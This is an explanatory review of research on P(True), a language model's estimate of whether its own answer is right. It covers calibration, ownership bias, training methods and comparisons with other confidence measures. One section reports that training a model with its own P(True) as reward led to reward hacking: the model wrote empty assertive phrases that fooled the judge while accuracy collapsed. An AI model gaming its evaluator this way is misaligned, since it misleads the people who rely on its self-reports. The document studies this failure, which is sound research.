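P(True) was on average 15.8 percentage points higher for answers in the model's own turn than for answers in the user's turn, and the ECE was 9.8 points worse. The researchers call this an ownership bias. The better-known tendency of chatbots to agree with their users would have had the opposite effect, raising the scores for the user's answers.

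The effect also appeared outside multiple choice. ECE was higher when the answer was in the model's turn rather than the user's, by 0.142 on the maths problems of GSM8K, 0.071 on TruthfulQA, and 0.063 on MMLU questions without listed options. The difference was 0.077 for GPT-5.2 on MMLU. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues propose fixing this by putting a model's answer in the user's turn before asking for its confidence, which requires no training.

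This remedy doesn't solve the other problem with self-evaluation, that a model's own mistakes look plausible to it, because they still do when the user appears to have made them. The MMLU experiment isolates the effect of framing because the researchers filled in all four options themselves, so the model hadn't chosen most of the answers that appeared in its turn.

For the same reason, the experiment may make the bias look less reasonable than it is. If a model picks the right option 75% of the time, its choice of an option is good evidence that the option is right. Here that evidence was false, so a model that sensibly relied on it would have appeared overconfident. This objection applies less to the results on open-ended questions. The paper describes those answers as self-generated, and the scores were still worse calibrated when the answers appeared in the model's turn.

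Alternatively, the user framing may simply lower every score. The MMLU test has three wrong options for every right one, so this alone would improve an overconfident model's calibration. A model that gave every option 0.45 would have an ECE of 0.20. If the user framing lowered every score to 0.29, the ECE would fall to 0.04, but the scores still wouldn't distinguish right options from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidence rose when the answer was in the model's turn, largely regardless of whether it was correct, which is consistent with this explanation. They did not compute AUROC, which would have shown whether the user framing also made the scores better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

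Another study did, although it used ratings from 0 to 10 instead of P(True). In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the correctness of code, and reported an AUROC of 0.99 when the code was in the user's turn and 0.92 when it was in the model's previous turn. Placing code in the model's turn raised the ratings of wrong code more than those of correct code, so in this case the framing affected discrimination as well as calibration. They also found that the bias was much weaker, or absent, when someone else had written the material. If that also applies to P(True), Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues may have understated the bias toward answers that a model really wrote, because they filled in the options themselves.

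Even with the user framing, the tuned models remained poorly calibrated on MMLU. Their average Brier score for P(True) was 0.208, and only Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 30B did better than a constant confidence of 0.25 would have. A model's confidences for the four options of a question should add up to 100%. The average total was 135% to 243% with the user framing and 198% to 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence.

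### Fine-tuning on marked answers

Xie and colleagues trained a model to judge its own answers rather than changing the prompt. They started from an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They had it answer training questions from GSM8K and TriviaQA, marked the answers automatically, and mixed right and wrong ones. Then they used the ordinary prediction loss to fine-tune the model to reply "Yes" or "No" when asked whether each answer was correct. The training also included the questions themselves and four classification tasks.

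The researchers also used the model's own answers to train it on the questions. Accuracy was 92.5% before this training. It fell to 83.1% when they trained on the solutions that come with GSM8K, and rose to 94.6% when they trained on correct solutions that the model had written itself.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same model with GRPO and DPO, two methods that reward good replies. GRPO is a common form of reinforcement learning, which here gave 1 point for a correct answer or verdict and 0 otherwise. DPO (direct preference optimisation) uses pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The table averages the results for the three tasks that used the Yes/No question: GSM8K, TriviaQA with supporting documents, and TriviaQA without them.

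| Further training of Qwen3-4B | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.822 | 0.161 |
| Fine-tuning on marked answers | 0.910 | 0.049 |
| GRPO | 0.851 | 0.131 |
| DPO | 0.777 | 0.114 |

Fine-tuning improved both measures considerably. Rescaling alone could not have raised AUROC this much, so the model had learned to rank its answers better. In the study's headline figures, AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 and ECE fell from 0.163 to 0.034, but these figures also include the four classification tasks, where the score was the probability of the chosen label, not P(True).

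Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the self-evaluation figures only partly support this. DPO lowered the average AUROC, mostly because of a drop from 0.773 to 0.629 on GSM8K, while GRPO improved both measures on all three tasks. The original model had already undergone reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what the first round did.

The distribution of the scores supports their theory better. The researchers sorted the TriviaQA answers (given without documents) by score and divided them into ten equal groups. Each cell of the next table gives the share of correct answers, then the average score.

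| Group, from lowest scores to highest | No further training | Fine-tuned on marked answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 16.5%, 0.000 | 5.3%, 0.119 | 14.4%, 0.000 |
| Third | 23.9%, 0.234 | 15.2%, 0.228 | 16.7%, 0.000 |
| Fifth | 45.4%, 1.000 | 44.0%, 0.457 | 44.4%, 0.011 |
| Seventh | 73.8%, 1.000 | 81.3%, 0.784 | 79.5%, 1.000 |
| Tenth | 94.3%, 1.000 | 97.6%, 0.938 | 96.3%, 1.000 |

In the original model, the top six groups all had average scores that round to 1.000, although their accuracy ranged from 45% to 94%. Information about correctness was present only in the digits lost to rounding. GRPO kept the scores at the extremes but moved the jump from 0 to 1 closer to the point where half the answers are right, which a reward for correct verdicts favours. The fine-tuned model's scores followed its accuracy fairly closely across the whole range.

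Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only when the model's confidence in its first answer is below a threshold. With the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a search only from 25% to 31%. With the fine-tuned model, the share rose from 1.6% to 83.5%, so the threshold gave much more control over the number of searches. At a threshold of 0.7, the system achieved 95% of the possible gain in accuracy while searching on 58% of the questions.

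The researchers tested the model on the same seven tasks they had used for training, so it is unknown whether the improvement carries over to new tasks. In 2022, GPT-3's trained True/False signal did badly on a different kind of question.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If reinforcement learning causes overconfidence because the reward takes no account of confidence, changing the reward could prevent it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, proposed such a method, called RLCR. The model reasons in writing, gives an answer and then writes down a confidence c. The reward is

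reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score of the stated confidence. RLCR therefore trains a written number, not P(True), but the idea could apply to either.

For an answer that has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when c equals p, so the model gains nothing from exaggerating. At that point the expected reward is

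p − p(1 − p) = p²

This still rises with p, so training should also favour the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, the model could earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer, because a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 would earn 0, while an honest confidence of 0.5 would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. Damani and colleagues prove that rewards of their kind avoid this as long as the penalty is bounded, as the Brier score is. They report that ordinary reinforcement learning harmed calibration and RLCR improved it.

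Ni and colleagues compared RLCR with their own method in September 2026. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 40,000 maths problems and evaluated it on five sets of maths questions. RLCR reduced the ECE of the model's stated confidence from 0.508 before training to 0.105, and raised the AUROC from 0.631 to 0.857. Accuracy also rose, from 47.3% to 53.9%, but ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 63.8%, so RLCR's better calibration came with accuracy about ten percentage points lower. The stated confidences were also crude, with more than 99% of them in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale on one set of competition problems.

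The accuracy loss probably occurs because the two goals require conflicting changes to the same parameters. RLCR applies its combined reward to everything the model writes, including the solution. DCPO, another method in the comparison, applies the calibration reward only to the tokens that state the confidence, and it lost about half as much accuracy. *RL-ARC* (October 2026) also combines a reward for correctness with the Brier score, and is meant to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

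### A separate network for confidence

Ni and colleagues avoid the conflict by estimating confidence outside the language model. While Qwen3-8B learns maths by ordinary reinforcement learning, their method, CoCal, stores the model's internal states for each answer and whether the answer was right. The training run produced 245,760 answers. A separate network with four hidden layers then learns to predict correctness from the stored states, which doesn't change how the language model learns.

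The table compares the methods on the maths questions and on five sets of factual questions that none of them was trained on. The P(True) score comes from the model after ordinary reinforcement learning, which did not train the score itself.

| Method | Accuracy, maths | ECE, maths | AUROC, maths | ECE, factual | AUROC, factual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 63.8% | 0.343 | 0.859 | 0.531 | 0.694 |
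| RLCR | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 | 0.354 | 0.666 |
| DCPO | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 | 0.483 | 0.624 |
| CoCal | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 | 0.104 | 0.726 |

CoCal's ECE of 0.104 on factual questions comes from a variant trained with lower targets for right answers to questions the model usually gets wrong. The other figures are for the version trained on plain right/wrong labels.

On maths, untrained P(True) ranked answers about as well as RLCR's confidence and better than DCPO's. But it was poorly calibrated, giving an average score of 0.98 to answers that were right 64% of the time. On factual questions, DCPO lost most of its advantage in calibration and RLCR lost about a quarter, and both ranked answers worse than P(True) did. P(True) and CoCal scored the same answers, but RLCR and DCPO each scored a different set because they change how the model responds.

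CoCal kept much more of its calibration on the new questions. The researchers suggest that it benefits from the many mistakes a model makes early in training. To test this, they trained the same kind of network on the same number of answers from the finished model. This network was only a little worse on maths, with an ECE of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.872. The gap was wider on factual questions, where its AUROC was 0.667 against CoCal's 0.726. Training such a network afterwards could therefore provide much of the benefit on familiar tasks, although producing the new answers took 14 hours on one powerful graphics processor.

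The separate network adds only about 0.2 milliseconds per answer, but it needs access to the model's internal states. It resembles the calibrator that Mielke and colleagues built for BlenderBot. It also isn't self-evaluation in the usual sense, because nobody asks the model whether its answer is true. The model's own P(True) stays as overconfident as before.

### When P(True) is the reward

The methods above use answers marked right or wrong to improve a confidence score. Some researchers have instead tried using the score to improve the answers, which would allow training on questions with no known answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model solve GSM8K problems and then asked the same model, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability of "Yes", a form of P(True).

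At first this raised accuracy from about 30% to more than 90%, nearly as high as training with the true answers did.

The method compares several answers to the same problem. It subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, then makes the answers above the average more probable. Calibration matters little because the method uses only the differences between rewards. Halving the probability of "Yes" for every answer, for example, would lower every reward by the same amount and leave the differences unchanged. The model can learn from badly calibrated scores as long as they rank its answers to a problem correctly.

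However, the reward does not penalise a high P(True) for a wrong answer. Suppose a right answer has a P(True) of 0.90 and a wrong one 0.60. Their rewards are −0.11 and −0.51, so training favours the right answer. But if the model happens to write a wrong answer in a way that raises its P(True) to 0.99, that answer earns −0.01, the highest reward of the three, and training will make such answers more common.

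This happened when Rentschler and Roberts continued the training. Accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising, a failure known as reward hacking. The solutions became formulaic and disconnected from the problems. Some repeated the final answer over and over, and others contained empty phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

Using a fixed copy of the original model as the judge made little difference to accuracy in a shorter run. Averaging the judgements of four different models made the reward smoother, but accuracy eventually collapsed in the same way, because the model learned to produce wording that most of the judges accepted. Stopping early avoids the collapse, but it requires marked answers to show when accuracy has peaked.

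A small number of known answers helped much more. Accuracy remained stable when the judge's prompt included the correct answer for 10% of the problems, and declined slightly with only 1%. This may be partly because the reward is the logarithm of P(True). A judge given the right answer might assign a persuasive wrong one a P(True) of 0.001, for a reward of −6.9. That loss is far larger than the 0.1 gained by raising P(True) from 0.90 to 0.99.

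## Long answers and answers with written reasoning

Most of the answers discussed so far are a single name, number or letter, which one verdict of "True" or "False" can cover. A biography of 20 statements is harder to judge this way, because neither verdict describes it well if 19 statements are right and one is wrong. A model can also be fairly sure of each statement and still have good reason to doubt that all of them are right. If each has a 95% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

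Code and mathematics have a clearer standard, because a program either passes its tests or fails, and a solution's final number is either right or wrong. But the model still has to judge many steps with a single token, and a flawed step can lead to a correct result. In a worked solution that Kadavath and colleagues print, a shopper buys six peaches and the text says that "four peaches" cost 6 × $0.75, yet the final answer is right. A judge that checks every line might reject this solution even though a program that checks only the final number would accept it.

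### Programs and worked solutions in 2022

Another experiment from 2022 suggests why brainstormed alternatives helped less with programs and worked solutions than with short answers. Kadavath and colleagues drew 200 samples per question and measured how widely the answers varied, expecting less variation when a model knew the answer. On HumanEval this signal became less useful as the models grew, because larger models often wrote many different correct programs. If a model gives five different names for the third president, at least four must be wrong, but a list of five different programs is little evidence about whether any one of them is wrong.

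The 20 worked examples from the same test also helped less consistently on long answers. Among answers with a P(True) above 0.5, accuracy on HumanEval and GSM8K was higher with the fixed prompt than with the 20 examples, although the 20 examples gave the better Brier score. The researchers suggest that the length of the answers may be responsible. With five alternatives per example, the prompt contains 100 complete solutions before the case to be judged.

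The two measures can disagree because accuracy above 0.5 depends only on the answers scored above 0.5, while the Brier score uses the probability given to every answer. Suppose 30 of 100 answers are right. With one prompt, the model gives 0.6 to ten answers, nine of them right, and 0.45 to the rest. With another, it gives 0.7 to 30 answers, 21 of them right, and 0.13 to the rest. The first prompt has the higher accuracy above 0.5 (90% against 70%), but the second has the better Brier score (0.14 against 0.22, where lower is better) and puts more right answers above 0.5 (21 against 9).

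### Judging one claim at a time

For biographies and other factual texts, researchers can split the answer into short claims and ask the True/False question about each one. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so "She won it again in 1911" must become a sentence that names the person and the prize. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) gives each of the N claims a label y(i), which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and defines the factuality of the whole answer as

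y = (1 / N) Σ y(i)

If the claim scores are calibrated, their average is a good estimate of the share of claims that are true, even when errors tend to occur together. The chance that the whole answer is free of errors is much harder to estimate. With ten claims at 0.9 each, it is about 35% if the errors are independent, but it could be as high as 90% if the claims are always right or wrong together.

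*Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) used P(True) in this way, as a baseline for a new method called CCP. CCP measures how far the meaning of a claim would have changed if the model had written other tokens it could have chosen at each point. The task was to detect unsupported claims, as labelled by people or by FactScore, an automatic checker. The study measured ROC-AUC (another name for AUROC) and PR-AUC, which summarises the share of flagged claims that are unsupported as more claims are flagged.

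With the FactScore labels for English, CCP beat P(True) and every other method on both measures for every model, except that P(True) had the best PR-AUC for GPT-3.5-turbo. CCP may have done worse there because OpenAI's interface returned at most five alternative tokens, while CCP used ten for the other models. CCP's largest lead over its closest competitor was 0.07 in ROC-AUC and 0.09 in PR-AUC, for the model Jais 13b.

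*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) tested a different score, based on whether a model's other responses support each claim. Its AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 on biographies from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, indicates how well a score can work on individual claims.

An AUROC computed over the claims of many answers can be high even when the scores don't help find the false claims within each answer. Suppose a model gives 0.9 to all ten claims in a biography of a famous person, nine of which are right, and 0.3 to all ten claims in a biography of an obscure one, three of which are right. The AUROC over all 20 claims is 0.81, but within each biography it is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

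Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, report both kinds of AUROC for this reason. They built tasks with exactly one correct long output, such as multiplying two matrices, so that a program could mark every element without a fallible judge. Across more than 50 models, confidence often failed to separate right elements from wrong ones, even where it could separate right lines from wrong lines. Most of their confidence scores came from the probabilities of the answer's own tokens, so the result suggests that claim-by-claim P(True) may have the same problem but does not test it. They also found that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, which is a reason not to multiply claim scores as if errors were independent.

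Scoring claims separately also adds work. A biography with 30 claims needs 30 judgements, as well as a reliable way of splitting it.

### What the judge reads before its verdict

Many models now reason in writing before they answer, so there are three ways to ask for a verdict. The prompt can include only the final answer. It can also include the reasoning that produced the answer, as it did for the 2022 models on GSM8K. Or the judge can write new reasoning before the experimenter reads the probability of "True". These methods give different scores because the text before the verdict is different.

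*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) compared judging answers with and without the original reasoning. Three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 500 questions from each of several datasets, and ten models judged the answers. Without reasoning first, the judges wrote "certain" if they were sure an answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise.

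On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into Google, Qwen3-8B got only 23.2% right. The table shows the rates at which five of the judges accepted its right and wrong answers. These rates are calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, answer only | Right answers accepted, reasoning shown | Wrong answers accepted, answer only | Wrong answers accepted, reasoning shown |
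|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 97% | 77% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 83% | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% |

Seeing the reasoning made the two small judges accept almost every answer. The researchers conclude that strong judges can use reasoning as evidence, and DeepSeek did become slightly better at separating right from wrong answers. Claude's results support this conclusion less clearly. Its verdicts agreed with the truth more often when it saw the reasoning (84.0% against 75.8%), but mainly because it rejected more answers, and most of the answers were wrong. The AUROC of its verdicts fell from 0.81 to 0.74.

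Reasoning from a stronger model also misled strong judges. GPT-4o accepted 17% of DeepSeek-V3.1's wrong answers without seeing the reasoning and 87% with it, and Claude accepted 12% and 63%. Tu and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's reasoning looks plausible even when it leads to a wrong answer.

Easy questions can hide this effect. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of GSM8K questions correctly. Showing it the reasoning raised the share of answers it judged correctly from 75% to 95%, because it then accepted 99% of them. On a set of 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder maths problems, showing it the reasoning lowered that share from 68% to 58%.

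To test whether judges' verdicts depend on how smoothly the reasoning reads, the researchers inserted four true but irrelevant statements into it, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. The answers stayed the same, so a judge assessing only their correctness would have had no reason to change its verdict. When the statements came at the beginning, Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91% to 61%, and GPT-4o's fell from 49% to 18%. Placing them at the end lowered the rates only to 86% and 39%.

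### When the model judges its own reasoning

In another condition, the Qwen3 models judged their own answers immediately after giving them. The next table shows what percentage of its Natural Questions answers each model accepted.

| Model | Answers that were right | Judging itself | Same model as separate judge, reasoning shown | Same model as separate judge, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 36.6% | 61.4% | 61.7% | 53.7% |
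| Qwen3-14B | 41.4% | 71.5% | 70.9% | 60.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.9% | 79.5% | 83.9% | 85.1% |

For the two smaller models, self-judging gave nearly the same acceptance rate as judging separately with the reasoning visible. Tu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning itself misleads the judge, whether or not the judge is a separate model. The largest model's results fit this conclusion less well, since it accepted slightly fewer answers when it saw the reasoning.

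The result suggests little of the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found, in which a model trusts an answer more when the answer is in the model's own turn. But their experiments changed only whose turn the answer was in, while the self-judging prompt also asked for the answer and the verdict in a single reply. Written verdicts may also fail to show a shift in probability too small to change the word the model writes.

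### Appending the check to a maths solution

*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) tested P(True) on answers with visible reasoning. Five open-weight models solved problems from GSM8K, SVAMP (simpler word problems) and GSMHard (GSM8K with larger numbers). For standard P(True), the researchers copied the question and the complete solution into a new prompt. In a version that takes less compute, they appended the True/False question to the original response.

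The second version uses less compute because a model stores intermediate results for text it has already processed. If these are still in memory, the model needs to process only the short question at the end, not the whole solution again. This reduced the number of tokens processed for the check by 88% on average.

The appended check had an equal or lower ECE in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. The table gives the results for GSM8K and GSMHard, along with the share of answers that were wrong.

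| Model | GSM8K, wrong | ECE, new prompt | ECE, appended | GSMHard, wrong | ECE, new prompt | ECE, appended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.176 | 0.097 | 0.030 | 0.650 | 0.333 | 0.465 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.225 | 0.055 | 0.092 | 0.742 | 0.251 | 0.481 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 8B | 0.350 | 0.315 | 0.270 | 0.680 | 0.634 | 0.608 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.190 | 0.183 | 0.168 |
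| Qwen3 4B | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.299 | 0.285 | 0.287 |

Ma and colleagues describe the calibration of the two versions as comparable, which is fair for the DeepSeek and Qwen models. For both Llama models, however, appending the check made calibration much worse on GSMHard. Appending it may have raised their scores, which would harm calibration most where most answers are wrong, but this is a guess because Ma and colleagues do not report average scores. They also do not report AUROC, so the saving in computation might come with better or worse ranking.

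The Qwen models have a low ECE on GSM8K mostly because they make few mistakes. If a model gives every answer a P(True) of 1, its ECE equals its share of wrong answers, and the Qwen models come very close to that. DeepSeek's ECE is also close to its error rate, but grading errors may partly explain its figures. The grading program looked for the final number after a marker that this model had not learned to use, so it may have counted some right answers as wrong.

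The probabilities of the final answer's tokens were even more extreme. For Qwen3 8B, their average probability gave an ECE equal to the error rate, to three decimal places, on all three datasets. The reasoning has usually determined the final number before the model writes it, so that number is highly probable even if an early step was wrong. Averaging over the whole solution instead gave a lower ECE in all 15 combinations. In an example with Llama 3.1 8B, the average token probability drifted upward during solutions that ended correctly and downward during those that did not.

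### Confidence before and after reasoning

A confidence given before any reasoning and one given afterwards estimate different things. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, write them as

before: P(correct | question)

after: P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

A model's confidence before reasoning should match how often it solves the question over many attempts, while its confidence afterwards should reflect whether this attempt succeeded. If a model solves a question in six attempts out of ten, the ideal confidence beforehand is 0.6, but a perfect judge of the finished answers would give 1 to the six correct ones and 0 to the other four.

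*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that confidence stated after answering was usually better calibrated and more predictive of correctness than confidence stated beforehand. The gains were modest overall and largest in mathematics. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) found that reasoning made Claude Sonnet 4.6's stated confidence in its answers to logic problems less reliable, raising its ECE from 0.341 to 0.472 and lowering its AUROC from 0.767 to 0.695.

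Comparisons between models also give conflicting results. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models state their confidence more accurately than other models, including on trivia questions, where both kinds of model have similar accuracy. Amit and colleagues found that reasoning raised accuracy on their long tasks but made confidence worse at ranking the results. Different measures of confidence may explain part of this conflict. Reasoning may also correct the obvious mistakes and leave those that are harder to detect.

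None of these four comparisons measures the probability of "True", so they are indirect evidence about P(True). They suggest that P(True)'s usefulness after reasoning will depend on the task.

### Why the probability moves toward 0 or 1

When a judge reasons before its verdict, the experimenter has to find "True" or "False" after the reasoning. By then the judge may have written "so the proposed answer is correct", which makes "True" almost certain to follow. The probability of "True" then mainly measures whether the verdict agrees with the argument before it.

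The uncertainty moves to the choice of argument. The overall probability of "True" is an average over all the arguments r that the judge might write:

P(True) = Σ P(r) × P(True | r)

Suppose 70% of a judge's arguments would end in favour of an answer and 30% against it. P(True) averaged over all the arguments is about 0.7, but an experimenter who measures it after a single argument will get a value close to 1 or 0.

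This can make calibration much worse. Suppose that 70% of such answers are right, and that the judge argues that an answer is right 70% of the time, whether or not it is. Giving every answer a score of 0.7 would result in an ECE of 0and a Brier score of 0.21. Giving each answer a score of 1 or 0 based on a single argument would raise both to 0.42. Averaging the scores from several arguments per answer moves them toward 0.7, but each argument may take hundreds of tokens or more.

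Extreme scores, close to 0 or 1, are appropriate when the reasoning correctly shows whether the answer is right, for instance by redoing a calculation. They are miscalibrated only when the arguments are wrong more often than the scores imply.

Small differences between scores near 1 can still rank answers, as they did for Xie and colleagues' original model. But when the score follows written reasoning, these differences may depend on how emphatically the argument ended rather than on how good it was. A confident wrong argument will then rank a wrong answer above most right ones.

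Ma and colleagues showed how far rescaling can repair extreme scores, although their models did not write new reasoning before the verdict. They used answers already marked right or wrong to fit two numbers, a and b:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

For Qwen3 4B on GSMHard, a was 0.11 and b was −0.18. Rescaling with these values turns a P(True) of 0.9999 into 0.70 and one of 0.99 into 0.58, and it reduced the ECE from 0.285 to 0.092. On SVAMP, a was −0.30 for the same model, so rescaling reversed the order of the scores. Evidently, the answers used for fitting were not more likely to be right when their P(True) was higher. The ECE still fell, from 0.058 to 0.032, because 94% of the model's test answers were right and the rescaled scores were close to that figure.

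## How P(True) compares with other measures of confidence

P(True) requires another model call for every answer, so it is worth using only if it works better than scores that need less computation, or nearly as well as scores that need more. The main alternatives are sequence likelihood, agreement among samples, semantic entropy and stated confidence.

### How the rivals work

Sequence likelihood costs nothing extra, because the model has already computed a probability for each token it wrote. Researchers usually take logarithms, which turn the product of the probabilities into a sum. They use either the sum or the average over the N tokens of the answer:

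summed = Σ log p(token)

averaged = (1 / N) Σ log p(token)

Summing token log-probabilities penalises long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer has a likelihood of 0.59 and a 20-token answer 0.12, although the average per token is the same. Averaging removes this penalty, but Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) point out in *Semantic Uncertainty* that it assumes long answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes true.

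Agreement among samples is the share of samples that give the same answer. Kuhn and colleagues developed a related measure, semantic entropy, which is higher when the samples spread over more meanings. A small model trained to recognise implications puts two samples in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The entropy is then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

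where p(c) is the probability of group c. Kuhn and colleagues computed p(c) from the likelihoods of the samples. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, found that the share of samples in each group works about as well. This version needs no token probabilities.

Suppose a model names the capital of Australia five times, and the samples are "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "The capital is Canberra", "Sydney" and "Melbourne". The agreement score is 0.6 for Canberra and 0.2 for each of the other cities. The semantic entropy is

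−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.95

Without grouping, the three wordings of Canberra would count as different answers, and the entropy would be 1.61, the maximum for five samples. The next table compares this case with others.

| Five samples | Agreement score for Canberra | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra five times | 1.0 | 0 |
| Canberra three times, Sydney twice | 0.6 | 0.67 |
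| Canberra three times, Sydney once, Melbourne once | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| Five different cities, one of them Canberra | 0.2 | 1.61 |

Agreement scores each answer separately, while semantic entropy gives the whole question one score, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" would both get 0.95 in the third row. Semantic entropy also isn't a probability, so you can't compute its ECE or Brier score without first converting it to a probability.

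Both measures fail when a model makes the same mistake every time. If all five samples say Sydney, the agreement score for Sydney is 1 and the entropy is 0. P(True) could in principle catch this mistake, because it asks the model a new question.

The last alternative, stated confidence, is a number or phrase the model writes, either with its answer or in reply to a second prompt. The table shows how much computation each measure needs for one question, where k is the number of samples for methods that need several.

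| Measure | Answers written | Further calls to the model | Needs token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0 or 1 | No |
| P(True), plain | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Agreement | k | 0 | No |
| Semantic entropy | k | 0 | Only in the original version |
| P(True) with the samples listed | k | 1 | Yes |

Agreement and semantic entropy also need a way to group the samples. Ten samples require up to 45 pairwise comparisons, but Kuhn and colleagues found that these take little computation, since the model that compares the samples is much smaller than the one that writes them.

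### P(True) against the likelihood of the answer

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, a May 2026 study by the independent researcher Aditya Phalod, compares P(True) with sequence likelihood. Five open-weight models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, and from TruthfulQA.

Phalod listed the options in the prompt and, instead of having the models write answers, scored each option by the log-likelihood of its text as the continuation. The option with the highest score became the answer. A softmax then converted the options' scores into shares that add up to 1, and the chosen option's share was the confidence in that answer.

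Phalod did this once with summed and once with averaged log-likelihoods. It then used the normalised version of P(True), which adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and of "False", to score the answer picked by averaged log-likelihood. The table gives the accuracy of the answers picked by averaged log-likelihood and the AUROC of each confidence score.

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Averaged likelihood | Summed likelihood | P(True) |
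|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ARC | 60.2% | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 1.5B, ARC | 49.2% | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 |
| Phi-2, ARC | 53.4% | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, ARC | 27.9% | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, ARC | 27.8% | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 52.9% | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Qwen 1.5B, TruthfulQA | 43.9% | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
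| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 46.8% | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 26.5% | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 8B, TruthfulQA | 40.1% | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

On ARC, P(True) was the best of the three scores for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. Its lead over average likelihood was largest for Qwen 7B, at 0.33, with a 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood beat P(True) for all five models. TinyLlama's P(True) was worse than guessing, because wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. Reversing the scores would have given an AUROC of 0.637, but knowing to reverse them requires answers already marked right or wrong.

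P(True)'s large gains on ARC are partly due to a weak baseline, since average likelihood was close to chance. Phalod did not test the probability of an option's number, the measure closest to the letter probabilities that were well calibrated in 2022. P(True)'s lead over that measure might have been much smaller.

The comparison with summed likelihood is also uneven, because summed likelihood is tested on the answers it ranks highest, while the other two scores are tested on the answers ranked highest by average likelihood. The DeepSeek results are also weak evidence about models trained to reason, because this model normally writes out its reasoning before answering and couldn't do so here. Its accuracy on ARC was barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

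A second version of the True/False prompt differed only in its opening, which framed the task as an audit of the answer. On ARC, this changed the AUROC by less than 0.01 for Phi-2 and both Qwen models. On TruthfulQA, it raised Qwen 1.5B's AUROC from 0.548, which was below the AUROC of average likelihood, to 0.620, which was slightly above it. Summed likelihood still beat P(True) on TruthfulQA for every model.

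On ARC, Qwen 7B's P(True) scores ranked answers very well but were poorly calibrated. Their ECE was 0.239, compared with 0.166 for averaged likelihood and 0.155 for summed likelihood. On TruthfulQA, the ECE of P(True) was 0.351.

When models write their own answers to TruthfulQA, sequence likelihood can do much worse than a separate Yes/No question about whether the answer is true. Ren and colleagues found that for PaLM 2, summed likelihood had an AUROC of 0.398, averaged likelihood 0.501 and the Yes/No question 0.738. For GPT-3, the figures were 0.405, 0.421 and 0.485, all below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

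One likely reason for the difference is that Phalod compared each option with the others for the same question. A raw likelihood involves no such comparison, and it is low for any answer that is long or contains rare words, whether or not the answer is right.

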